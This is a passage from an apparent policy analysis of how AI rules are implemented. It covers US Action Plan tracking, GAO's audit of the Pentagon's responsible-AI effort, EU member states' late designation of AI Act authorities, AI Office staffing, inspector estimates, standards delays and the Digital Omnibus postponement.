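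The problem is bigger for America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 with 103 recommendations, mostly for federal agencies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) graded them as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed a public administrative output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the remaining 33 could not be publicly verified. Agencies may therefore have completed anywhere from seven to 40, depending on how many of those 33 they finished.

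The Wilson Center calls this significant progress, and by the standard of activity it is. Most of the evidence, though, consists of things like guidance, task forces and requests for information. For example:

- The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, has set up ways for them to buy AI systems. GAO found that it and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.
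- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, has published several evaluations, but there is no public record of how agencies use them in their decisions.
- The Department of Commerce received 78 applications to its programme for exporting American AI, and by late August it had not publicly named any priority packages.
- The Department of Energy chose four federal sites for data centres. The audit found no completed data centre and no delivered power.

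Agencies had done best on recommendations that one department could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that needed construction, money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. This is roughly what Pressman and Wildavsky's account of joint action would predict, but it supports that account only modestly, because power lines take more than a year to build even when everybody agrees.

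A completed item also doesn't show that the plan caused the work. The Wilson Center counts the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, as progress on the Action Plan, and reports that it has supported more than 600 research teams. But the National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024 because the 2023 order required it, so the same programme has been counted as progress under two presidents' policies. The Department of Energy had also identified 16 possible sites for data centres three months before the plan came out. A "started before the policy" column would identify both cases.

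### The Pentagon's plan for responsible AI

GAO reviewed an older plan, from the Department of Defense, and could question the officials involved. In 2021, the department set out six tenets for responsible AI, covering oversight, testing and training, among other things. In its 2022 plan, it turned them into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned these to offices, which had to find the staff and expertise themselves. According to Military Times, GAO found that 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026.

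The office in charge is that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Its Responsible AI Division had permission to fill ten posts and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring, which began in August 2025 when the department moved the whole office under its research and engineering chief. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes the memo ordering the move, which described it as directly implementing the Action Plan. The reorganisation therefore counts as progress on one policy but helped to keep posts empty under another, and a tracker for either policy alone would miss the connection.

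The Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's branches were supposed to sort out common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its tasks included writing the plan, MeriTalk reported when the department created the council. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. Four branches told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together could have eased. They included the Joint Staff, which had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned article *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has since resumed, but it has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it should meet.

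GAO also asked about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets. But officials on four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these gaps. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the answers about ten projects show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

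It is unclear whether a project that ignores a tenet has broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Grading the 64 efforts also measures progress towards a goal that the department has since partly redefined. A January 2026 strategy said that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

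Weak will looks like a better explanation for this than a shortage of capacity. The department had asked for $435 million for the Chief Digital and AI Officer in its 2025 budget, so seven empty posts are hard to blame on a lack of money. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". But officials on the projects said that more access to expertise would help them, which suggests a shortage of capacity, and a reorganisation can delay hiring that leaders do want.

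GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs, and the department agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, so its record on older recommendations is more informative. In August 2024 it promised to label its AI jobs by September 2026 so that it could identify its AI workforce, but said it needed more money to do everything GAO had asked. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. GAO does credit the department with meeting an earlier recommendation by setting up a yearly review of its AI strategy. In the new report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two recommendations that remain open. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, one is to specify which organisations handle which parts of AI collaboration,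 and the other is to set an owner and a timeline for identifying the AI workforce.

### Choosing who checks

Agencies know the most about their own work and can report on it fastest. They also have an obvious reason to overstate how much they have completed, as the White House's two claims of full completion suggest. Its fact sheets listed some activities that matched no requirement in the order. Still, the fact sheets gave outsiders a list of claims to check, which is much easier than searching 200 agencies' websites for signs of activity.

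Academics and think tanks are independent, and anyone can follow their links and dispute a grade. They can publish within weeks of a deadline. But they work mainly from public evidence, so no outside tracker could have found that the Pentagon's council had stopped meeting unless somebody had announced or leaked it.

Auditors can question the officials responsible for carrying out a policy. In an earlier check of federal AI requirements, GAO listed the duties much as Stanford's researchers had, but it also interviewed those officials. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Auditors are slow, though. Following a request in a 2024 Senate report, GAO published its findings on the council fourteen months after the council had started meeting again. GAO also relied on officials' own accounts for much of its information, and it can't force a department to act.

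An agency's internal auditor may find a problem before GAO does. The DoD Inspector General found that two of the department's founding documents on AI were still drafts in June 2024, which left the AI office's role unclear to the people who had to work with it. GAO was still asking for clearer roles more than two years later.

These checkers work best in sequence. The agency first publishes its own table with a link to the evidence in every row, outsiders then test the links, and auditors use interviews to check the rows that outsiders could not settle. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report tied to the Action Plan's 103 recommendations, which would be the first step. For now, auditors could start with 33 rows.

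## Appointing and staffing the authority

The EU AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and tell the Commission which body would be the single point of contact. Fifteen months later, 16 of the 27 had not finished, according to a November 2026 Politico report, details of which appeared on the Greek news site ot.gr. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen a body, and the other ten had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval.

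### Counting the countries that were ready

*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a week before the deadline, 21 governments had not yet put a law to their parliaments, and 13 had not announced which bodies they planned to appoint. Only Denmark and Lithuania had finished the legal work. A month after the deadline, seven countries were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and tracks each country's progress, counted nine countries as complete in June 2026.

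| Date | Countries | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | 2 | Legal designation finished | Pinto |
| 3 September 2025 | 7 | Countries on the Commission's list | ECO News |
| March 2026 | 8 | Single points of contact on the same list | Marcelin |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 | Both kinds of authority designated | Future of Life Institute |
| November 2026 | 11 | All countries except the 16 late ones | ot.gr |

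The figures in the column don't measure the same thing, although they rise smoothly. The list of contact points on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page included three countries whose decisions were still awaiting final adoption, but left out Denmark, whose law had taken effect on the day of the deadline. Spain was on the list from the start and has had a dedicated AI agency since 2023, but it is missing from the nine because its parliament had not passed the law naming a notifying authority.

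In June, the Future of Life Institute counted Hungary as complete because a government decree had made the Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. Five months later, Hungary was listed among the six countries with no body at all. Either Hungary has reversed its decision or one of the two counts is wrong.

### What a country lacks without an authority

The AI Act binds companies directly, so its bans apply in both Croatia and Denmark. But a body can enforce them only if national law gives it the power, and each country must also set its own penalties. Without a market surveillance authority, nobody in the country can demand a provider's data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely or order corrections. There is also nobody to take complaints, which the authority must accept from anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act.

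If a Croatian office worker suspects that her employer uses software to read emotions from her face, she can complain to the data protection authority that the employer is misusing her personal data. The AI Act bans such software in most workplaces, but nobody in Croatia can act on her complaint under that Act.

All 27 countries have named the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies. The Act allows these bodies to see the documents that companies must keep on high-risk systems and to ask a market surveillance authority to test a system, but they cannot request a test in a country that has no such authority. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page explains that the AI Office and other countries' authorities send their questions to the contact point, so cross-border cases also suffer when a country lacks one.

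The lack of a notifying authority matters less, since companies can generally use a notified body in another member state.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will be most of the national authorities' work, until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now a country that is late in appointing its authority mainly leaves the bans unenforced. It also loses preparation time, because a regulator that does not know whether it will get the job can't sensibly recruit for it. Estonia's government expects to take the necessary decisions at the start of the next parliament's term, in 2027. If the law then took until autumn to pass, the new authority would have a few months at most to hire and train people.

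### Why governments were late

Pinto found three causes of delay. In France, ministries and regulators reportedly took months to settle who would get which powers. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, but parliament was still examining it when the deadline passed and had not adopted it by June 2026. Germany's early election in 2025 slowed other work, and its cabinet did not adopt a bill until February 2026.

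The delays look like Pressman and Wildavsky's complexity of joint action, where each step needs somebody else's agreement and nobody strongly opposes the result. None of them came from a shortage of money or staff. Most governments planned to give the work to existing bodies, and naming those bodies took little of either.

The legal route also affected how quickly countries appointed their authorities. Ireland named its first authorities by ministerial order, four days before the deadline. Most countries that needed an act of parliament finished later, although Denmark met the deadline. But an order has limits, and Ireland still needs a full law to create the office meant to coordinate its regulators.

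ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, partly blames the EU for the delay because it amended its AI rules in the meantime. The Commission proposed those amendments in November 2025, three months after the deadline, so they can't explain why a country missed it, though they may well explain why some governments then stopped hurrying.

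### What the Commission has done about it

On 25 June 2025, less than six weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department, wrote to every member state. The covering email called the letter a "courtesy reminder". In the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025), Viola asked for each authority's name and legal powers, the rules on penalties, and a report on its funding and staff that assessed whether they were adequate. Governments that were going to be late had to describe the remaining steps, the expected date, and any political factors that might change it.

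The question about staff and money is the most useful one, because the answers can reveal an authority that has been appointed but lacks the means to do its work. The Commission's public list gives only the names of the contact points. Adding the answers about staff and money to that list would let outsiders see which authorities are able to carry out inspections.

If reminders fail, the Commission can open an infringement procedure. It sends a letter of formal notice, which the government has two months to answer. The Commission can then issue a "reasoned opinion" and finally take the country to the EU's Court of Justice. These procedures are routine. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes one batch of cases in which 26 countries received letters over gas-market rules and all 27 over industrial pollution. Those cases concerned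 directives, which countries must write into national law, and did not involve the AI Act.

For more than a year, outsiders have been asking the Commission to be tougher. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), published that September, 31 civil society groups complained about the missed deadlines. Digital-rights groups have also asked the Commission to make governments fund their authorities properly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November the Commission criticised Estonia's delay and called for quick action. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking for formal proceedings against the late countries, which suggests that it had not yet opened them.

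Formal proceedings would probably lead more governments to name an authority, because they give ministers a reason to prioritize a bill. They would do less for staffing. A government can end the embarrassment by naming its telecoms regulator and giving it no new posts. The Commission would then have to argue about what "adequate" resources means, which is much harder than proving a missed deadline. The Commission is also badly placed to be strict about deadlines because it proposed postponing some of the Act's own.

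### One regulator, many regulators, or Brussels

The Act lets each government decide how to arrange its authorities. Cyprus chose the simplest arrangement and made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the contact point. This gives companies and citizens one place to go and keeps the few AI experts together, but a communications regulator knows little about medical devices or lending.

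Ireland instead spread AI oversight across fifteen existing bodies. They include the central bank, the data protection commission, the railway and media regulators, the health service and the commission that handles workplace disputes, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*. Each knows its own industry and the firms in it, but their responsibilities can overlap. If an Irish bank uses AI to sort job applications, the central bank knows the bank, the workplace commission knows hiring law, and the data protection commission knows what the bank may do with applicants' data, so somebody has to decide which of them leads.

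Ireland has set up a committee of all fifteen regulators, which first met on 16 September 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The government also plans a National AI Office to coordinate the regulators, serve as the contact point and give them access to shared technical experts. It expected to have the office in place by August 2026.

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act*, mapped 30 European countries and classed 67% as spreading out enforcement and 26.7% as centralising it. These percentages are rough, because Austria and Belgium count as centralised although neither had formally appointed anyone, and Italy counts as spread out although its law gives market surveillance to a single cybersecurity agency. Still, countries clearly prefer to use existing sector regulators, and there is a good argument for doing so. AI is now part of ordinary products, and CMS's *There are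 around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues that whoever already checks a product should check the AI inside it. Cabas Arráiz lists only 41 such authorities, and the difference depends almost entirely on whether one counts those that inspect products such as toys and lifts.

The drawback of this model is inconsistency within and between countries. EU data protection law requires national authorities to work together on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", while the AI Act relies more on an advisory board and the contact points. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reported that officials favoured contact points and stronger EU-level coordination but expected no quick solution.

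Pakosta would prefer one AI supervisor for the whole EU, and said that Estonia was working on the issue with Finland's prime minister. Estonia has a real reason to want this, since a country of about 1.4 million people has few AI specialists and would have to hire many of them to run a serious inspectorate. The proposal is also convenient for Estonia because the country is late. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported calls for a European agency for digital rules in general.

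An EU supervisor would be better suited to overseeing software sold unchanged in 27 countries than to overseeing deployers. An inspector checking whether staff at a hospital in Tartu review the system's advice as the law requires, for example, needs to speak Estonian and be able to get there. Creating the agency would also require a new EU law, and governments that expected an EU agency would have even less reason to build their own authorities in the meantime.

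New York has split the work by function, with DIGIT receiving the reports and the Attorney General suing over most breaches. The Attorney General's new AI unit will protect residents' safety and privacy from AI harms in general, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026), so it will have to divide its time among frontier developers, chatbots and data brokers. The arrangement can work if DIGIT refers cases that are ready for court. If it can't, the Attorney General will need separate engineers, and the state will hire twice for the same rare skills.

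### Staffing the EU's AI Office

Moving enforcement to Brussels helps only if the EU can hire the staff to do it. The AI Office began in 2024, and published figures for its staff seem to conflict, mostly because they describe different dates and units.

In autumn 2025 the whole EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, told a member of parliament that it had more than 140. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office therefore seems to have added only about half the people it had planned to, and to have taken longer than planned.

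On 28 July 2026 Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would police the most advanced models had 36 people. That figure may be for the safety unit without support staff or unfilled posts, so the safest estimate is that about 40 people do this work. Since 2 August 2026 they have been able to demand documents, run evaluations, ask for access to models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

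The number 160 is also confusing because it has been used in two ways. In Transformer's article, it is the size the whole office would have reached with the 35 recruits. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in September 2026 for 160 people by 2030, but they were comparing that with the 36. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

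The 36 staff oversee companies like OpenAI. A Czech authority will inspect Czech hospitals, and how often will depend on how many inspectors the Czech government pays for. AI Founders confused these two kinds of supervision when it concluded from the 36 that Czech companies using AI in hospitals or recruitment need not fear random inspections for now.

The unit's 36 staff may be too few. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so the unit has a little over one person per signatory. Some signatories build nothing very dangerous and need little attention, but the few that build very dangerous models each have hundreds of people working on them. The unit's staff can read those companies' safety documents and ask good questions, but they would struggle to test several new models at once, or to investigate a serious incident during that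 testing.

### Why the AI Office finds it hard to hire

Recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax. That is high pay for most professions and most of Europe, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a donor to Transformer's publisher, said that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is unofficial pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed out that few AI experts hold a European passport, and that many of those who do move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

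The office has still made some good hires. It recruited 27 technology specialists in 2024 and attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. But in autumn 2025 it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

The UK institute has grown much faster. It opened in 2023 and by August 2025 had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than normal civil-service rates, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people have left the AI Office to join it.

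This shows that a government can hire scarce experts when it is determined to. It is weaker evidence about regulators, because the institute is not a regulator. It tests models and publishes research, and no British law requires it to inspect anybody or write legal decisions. Uuk suggested that this partly explains the difference, and researchers may well prefer that job. The two bodies also differ in funding, nationality rules, pay and city, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each factor matters. I would guess that the nationality rule matters a lot, because doubling salaries would not increase the number of Europeans who can do the work.

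### How many inspectors a country needs

National authorities face a more ordinary staffing question. An illustration with invented numbers shows how to approach it. Suppose a country has 1,000 high-risk systems, wants to inspect each one every five years, and needs 15 person-days per inspection. That makes 200 inspections and 3,000 person-days a year. An inspector who works about 200 days a year can do 13 of them, so the country needs 15 inspectors. In general,

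inspectors = (systems × days per inspection) ÷ (years between inspections × working days per year)

The answer moves a lot when the assumptions do. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Half of each inspector's time goes on complaints, training and court cases | 30 |
| Inspections every two years | 38 |
| 40 person-days per inspection | 40 |
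| 5,000 systems | 75 |

The authority can choose how often and how thoroughly to inspect, but it doesn't control the number of systems and may not know that number to within a factor of five.

Choosing carefully which systems to inspect in full would help the authority more than hiring extra inspectors. If it gave 900 of the 1,000 systems a two-day paperwork check and kept the full inspection for the 100 riskiest, it would need 660 person-days a year, or between three and four inspectors. Identifying the riskiest 100 again requires data.

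The estimate also matters when choosing a supervisory model. Fifteen inspectors in one office can specialise, cover for each other and learn from each other's cases. If they were spread evenly across Ireland's fifteen authorities, each authority would have one, and its AI work would stop whenever that inspector fell ill. If each of the 27 member states needed 15 inspectors, the total would be 405, nearly three times the staff of the whole AI Office. An EU supervisor could manage with fewer, since it would inspect a widely sold product once instead of 27 times, but it would still need far more staff than the EU has managed to recruit for AI supervision so far.

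### Countries with less to spend

Middle-income countries face the same arithmetic with less money and fewer specialists. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, are two former Bangladeshi civil servants who describe four cases:

- Bangladesh's 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. The proposed data authority will probably start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning.
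- Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet approved it in February 2026. The Responsible AI Office it promised does not exist.
- Rwanda estimated that its 2023 policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million by the end of that year. Its own Responsible AI Office has not opened.
- Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, which nobody has set up.

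These are mostly non-binding strategies, so the article's title slightly overstates the case. The Rwandan figure also dates from the year the policy began, when most of the money would be expected to be missing. But the pattern is consistent across four countries, which each promised a body and haven't built it.

Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index 2025, a comparison of 40 countries, in which middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points on their capacity to put regulation into practice. They conclude that the cause is structural and not a lack of political will. We would expect such a gap if money and skills were the problem, but it doesn't rule out a lack of political will. Rwanda raised internet access from 26% to 62% of its population in four years, so its government can carry out expensive projects when it makes them a priority. It may have judged, perhaps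 rightly, that internet access was worth more than an AI regulator.

They recommend starting smaller, with one well-funded regulator, trained civil servants, government databases that can exchange data, and two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. The staffing formula supports limiting the number of sectors. A regulator that covers only lending and health care might have 100 systems to inspect instead of 1,000, and two people could inspect them properly.

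### What would help

Higher pay is the obvious remedy for staff shortages, and it works best for a single body competing with industry, as the UK institute did. It works less well if 27 countries try it at once, because they would mostly be bidding for the same few people. No government will match the top companies' salaries. Faster hiring costs almost nothing by comparison, and an authority that loses candidates because hiring takes months should fix that before asking for more money. The Pentagon has had empty responsible-AI posts despite its large budget.

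Secondments (loans of staff) are quick, but they only move existing skills. An official lent from another ministry in Bangladesh brings knowledge of government but not of machine learning. Fellowships can bring in outsiders. In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, Siegel Singh (2026) recommends them to American states, which often lack technical staff, and notes that California has revamped a fellowship to place AI experts in its agencies and legislature. She suggests paying for fellowships from endowments or other private funds. This needs care if any of the money comes from AI companies, since fellows may hope to work for them afterwards.

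Pooling suits rare skills better than any of these. Few sector regulators need a full-time expert in testing models, but all of them will need one occasionally. Siegel Singh points to the United States Digital Service, a central team of technologists whose work other agencies paid for. She reports that it and similar teams recruited at less than half the private sector's cost and saved hundreds of millions of dollars on consultants. Ireland's planned office follows the same idea, and the EU has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts whom national authorities can ask for help. But a pool can't do routine inspections, and a panel of 60 would soon have a backlog if 27 countries used it regularly.

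Fees on industry can fund an authority when legislators cut its budget or never grant one. New York charges the large frontier developers for DIGIT's costs, and the same could work for ordinary high-risk systems. If each of the 15 inspectors in the example cost €100,000 a year, a fee of €1,500 per system would pay for all of them. That is small compared with the price of most hospital or recruitment software. The law has to set the fee so that companies can't bargain over it. The authority also has to know which companies to bill and be able to spend the money on posts that its pay rules allow it to fill.

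## Writing standards and guidance that can be checked

Even an authority with money and inspectors can't enforce a duty until someone has decided what counts as a breach. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". An inspector can't tell whether software for sorting job applications meets that requirement until someone has chosen a measure of accuracy, a minimum score and a test.

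### What "appropriate accuracy" leaves open

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. The software shortlists 100 people, of whom 60 are suitable. It has sorted 920 of the 1,000 correctly, so the company can advertise 92% accuracy. But a program that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate. Measured by the share of suitable applicants found, the software would score 60% and the program that rejected everybody would score zero.

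Whether finding 60% of suitable applicants is enough depends on what the software replaces. It would be better than recruiters who find half of them, but worse than recruiters who find 80%.

Then somebody has to design the test. If a fraction p of the suitable applicants gets through and the test includes n of them, chance alone moves the result by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

in either direction, 19 times out of 20. With 100 suitable applicants and a score of 60%, that is nearly ten percentage points. An authority with a threshold of 65% could not tell whether this software had failed. Halving the margin takes 400 suitable applicants, or 4,000 applications in all. The testers must also decide who counts as suitable. If they go by the company's past hiring decisions, and the software learned from the same decisions, it will score well even if those decisions were unfair.

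New York City's hiring law settles the measure (the impact ratio) and the test (the yearly audit) but sets no threshold.

The EU is likely to leave more to the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out what the technical standards for high-risk systems must contain. It defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and asks for standards under which providers choose their own metrics and levels, declare them, and measure them reliably. Standards may set metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified". This makes some sense, because no single number suits both a tumour detector and a tool for sorting job applications. But a company that declares 60% accuracy and achieves it would have a good argument that it complies. An inspector could catch a false declaration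 more easily than one that sets a low target.

"Mitigate systemic risk" is harder still. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", to find and reduce risks of large-scale harm. People who disagree about hiring software can at least run it on old applications and count its mistakes, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as exam questions or simulated tasks, and disagree about how well these predict the real risk.

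### One duty, from legal text to presumption

The EU usually keeps the law general and lets standards bodies supply the detail. Of the duties on high-risk systems, only Article 17's requirement that providers run a quality management system has gone through the whole procedure. Such a system consists of documented procedures for how providers design, test and monitor their products. The table compares this duty with the accuracy duty.

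| Step | Quality management (Article 17) | Accuracy (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission requests a standard | May 2023, renewed June 2025 | The same |
| Draft goes out for comment | 30 October 2025 | Separate project began 4 August 2026 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | |
| Standards bodies adopt the text | 12 July 2026 | |
| The Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | |
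| The duty applies | December 2027 or August 2028 | The same |

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards institutes. The request lists ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission sent the first version more than a year before the Act entered into force, so the experts began writing standards for a law that legislators were still changing.

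A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards, and experts join it through their national institutes. Adopting an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, would have been quicker. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had ruled this standard out because it has a different purpose and a different idea of risk. Roughly, the international standard helps an organisation manage threats to its own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people.

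Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources.

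After a standard is drafted, national institutes and other interested parties comment on it in a stage called the "enquiry". According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the enquiry on the quality management draft began on 30 October 2025. iTeh Standards also records that the formal vote closed in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert gives the dates of adoption and citation.

Citation gives the standard its legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", so the authority has to prove a breach. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they can't rely on the presumption. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so inspectors can work through them one by one. If a cited standard is poor, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw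 the citation.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstated the effect of the quality management standard by announcing it with the words "This standard changes everything". An inspector can check a quality management system by reading documents and interviewing staff, without measuring what the AI does, which may be one reason this standard came first. A company could follow every clause and still sell software that overlooks good applicants, although its procedures should make it more likely to notice the problem.

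### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver all the standards by April 2025. In September 2024 they warned the Commission of significant delays, and on 23 June 2025 the Commission gave them a new deadline of 31 August. They missed that too and aimed for 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the quality management standard was still the only one the Commission had cited, and the rest were in development.

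The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

The Commission fairly describes the subject as technically complex and novel, and the committee's consensus process is slow. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed on a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. That saves months, but the comments can't improve the version that companies will use first. The quality management standard seems to have gone to a formal vote anyway. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports two other changes, strict time limits for dealing with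 comments and Commission checks on every requested standard before its enquiry. Early checks look like the better idea, because they catch faults before hundreds of people have read the draft.

Two more drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the cybersecurity standard, went out for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is expected to appear in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The quality management standard took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation by the Commission. At that pace the Commission would cite the May drafts in spring 2027, well before the high-risk duties start.

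The accuracy standard may not be ready in time. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, listed accuracy and robustness together in one planned document. DIN now lists accuracy as a separate part, begun in August 2026. To be ready by 2 December 2027 at the same pace, the accuracy draft would have to go out for comment by about 18 December 2026. Meanwhile, the committee has finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, according to a list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The Commission had not requested that standard.

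There is also a dispute about who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, and that companies which must use the standards ought to help write them. But it also said it holds no official statistics and can see only which national institute appointed each expert. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing the experts' affiliations, and the "independents" might include consultants with industry clients. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked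 the Commission for more openness.

### The Digital Omnibus

Late standards became the main official reason for delaying the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. It delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

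Besides moving dates, the Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also made the Act's AI literacy duty checkable by requiring less of companies. The original Act required them to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff, which nobody could check. They must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. An inspector can easily see whether a company ran a training course.

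Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, had argued that standards and guidelines should exist before the rules apply, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Parliament and the member states accepted the Commission's argument that complying without standards would cost companies much more, and that the duties could not take effect properly while many countries had no authority in place. A company that guesses what "appropriate" means may have to redo the work when the standard appears, and the 27 countries may interpret the word differently.

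Opponents thought the delay would harm the people affected. EDRi, the network of digital-rights groups, saw the Omnibus as a rollback of protections. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the delay short and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the company that supplied the tool had no duty under the AI Act to test it or explain it to the employer.

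The postponement also rewards lateness, because governments that had not named an authority got more time and companies that had prepared early lost some of their advantage. A clause on existing products makes this worse. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes that design, though systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline. A later date therefore exempts more systems. The clause will matter more for products whose design stays the same for years than for software that companies rebuild every few months.

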